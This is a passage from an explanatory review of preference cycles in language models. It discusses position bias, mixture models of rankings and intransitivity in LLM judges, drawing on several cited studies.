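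These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models switch among fixed orderings. A Bradley–Terry list, with or without coin tosses, is a weighted average of strict rankings, so Chawla and colleagues' mixtures can never exceed the sum-to-2 limit. If the failures Wasson and colleagues found are substantial, no such mixture could match those choices exactly, however many lists it had. However, a mixture can predict choices better than a single list without matching them exactly. The two studies also used different models and questions, and Wasson and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning, while Chawla and colleagues left it on for their reasoning models.

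Averaging a model's sets can produce a fit to turn-taking even when no single set fits it. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both one ordering and turn-taking, including Gemini, which had not fitted turn-taking on any single set. Averaging sets that all fit turn-taking always produces another fit, so combining several wordings before testing biases the result towards turn-taking.

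### Noise and the order of the options

Many cycles arise from the language model's tendency to choose whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, which is a simpler cause than competing criteria. Suppose that a model always chooses the first option, and the observer presents each pair once in a random order. The record will look like coin tosses, in which a quarter of all triples form cycles. If the observer presents every pair in both orders and averages the results, all the frequencies will be one half. Two opposite criteria that each decide half of the choices could also produce these frequencies.

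The order of the options can have a very large effect on a model's choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, which found fewer cycles in more capable models, Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever of two work tasks came first by a factor of 257. Models that always or sometimes reasoned before answering generally had much weaker order biases than those that never did.

Position bias also accounts for part of the trend toward fewer cycles in more capable models. *AI Revealed Preferences* counts cycles in the models' raw choices, with one trial per pair. Without the most biased models, the correlation between capability and cycles weakens from −0.67 to −0.60 for questions. For work tasks, it is only −0.25 among the remaining 13 models, too weak to distinguish from chance. The researchers prefer to keep the biased models in, arguing that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for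 measuring coherence, but a cycle caused by position bias is not evidence about the number of criteria.

Wasson and colleagues also found that reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the model's ranking of the principles, or the triples that violated a ranking, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of Grok's sets, physically harming someone went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

When language models judge other models' answers, some preference cycles remain after correcting for the order in which the answers are shown. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that showing each pair in both orders reduced cycles by 17% to 44% for stronger judges. GPT-4-Turbo still produced cycles on prompts where position made no difference to its choices. Letting the judge declare ties made both the position bias and the cycles worse.

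Cycle rates also differ widely among judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which compares long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Asking the judge to reason before comparing two answers made it more accurate but produced more cycles, so carelessness alone does not explain them.

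If cycles came only from combining several consistent criteria, asking about one criterion at a time should eliminate them. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this by having judges assess answers separately on each item of a checklist. Cycles became less common but did not disappear. Some of the remaining cycles may be due to noise or the order in which the answers were shown. Any others arise either because checklist items combine several criteria or because the judge has criteria that don't rank the answers consistently. Every count of criteria in the earlier sections assumes that each criterion ranks the answers consistently.

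### From a good fit to the model's internal parts

A mixture that predicts new choices well is a useful description of behaviour. It can show that a model's average ranking obscures two very different patterns of answers, and estimate how often a user will encounter each one. But the number of lists in the mixture does not measure the number of parts inside the model.

The number of criteria depends on how much noise each list may contain. A single Bradley–Terry list gives some probability to every ranking of the items, so it would take many strict rankings to reproduce what Chawla and colleagues count as one criterion.

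Another reason is that a language model that answers immediately need not switch between criteria from one trial to the next. As Wasson and colleagues point out, the same question gives the same probabilities every time, and chance enters only when the software picks the reply. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 70%. The same calculation runs on every trial, including the 30% of trials that end in B. If that calculation involves several criteria, all of them may contribute every time, and the 70% may reflect how strongly they together favour A.

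Literal turn-taking is more plausible for models that write out their reasoning first. Chance affects each step of the reasoning, so it may focus on the victims' ages in one trial and on whether they were breaking the law in the next. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for such patterns in the written reasoning or examining the model's internal activity. If the considerations in the reasoning predicted which ordering the final choice followed, that would be evidence that the orderings correspond to something in how the model decides. A stronger test would be to find internal activity that correlates with one ordering, suppress it, and see whether only that ordering's share of the choices disappears.
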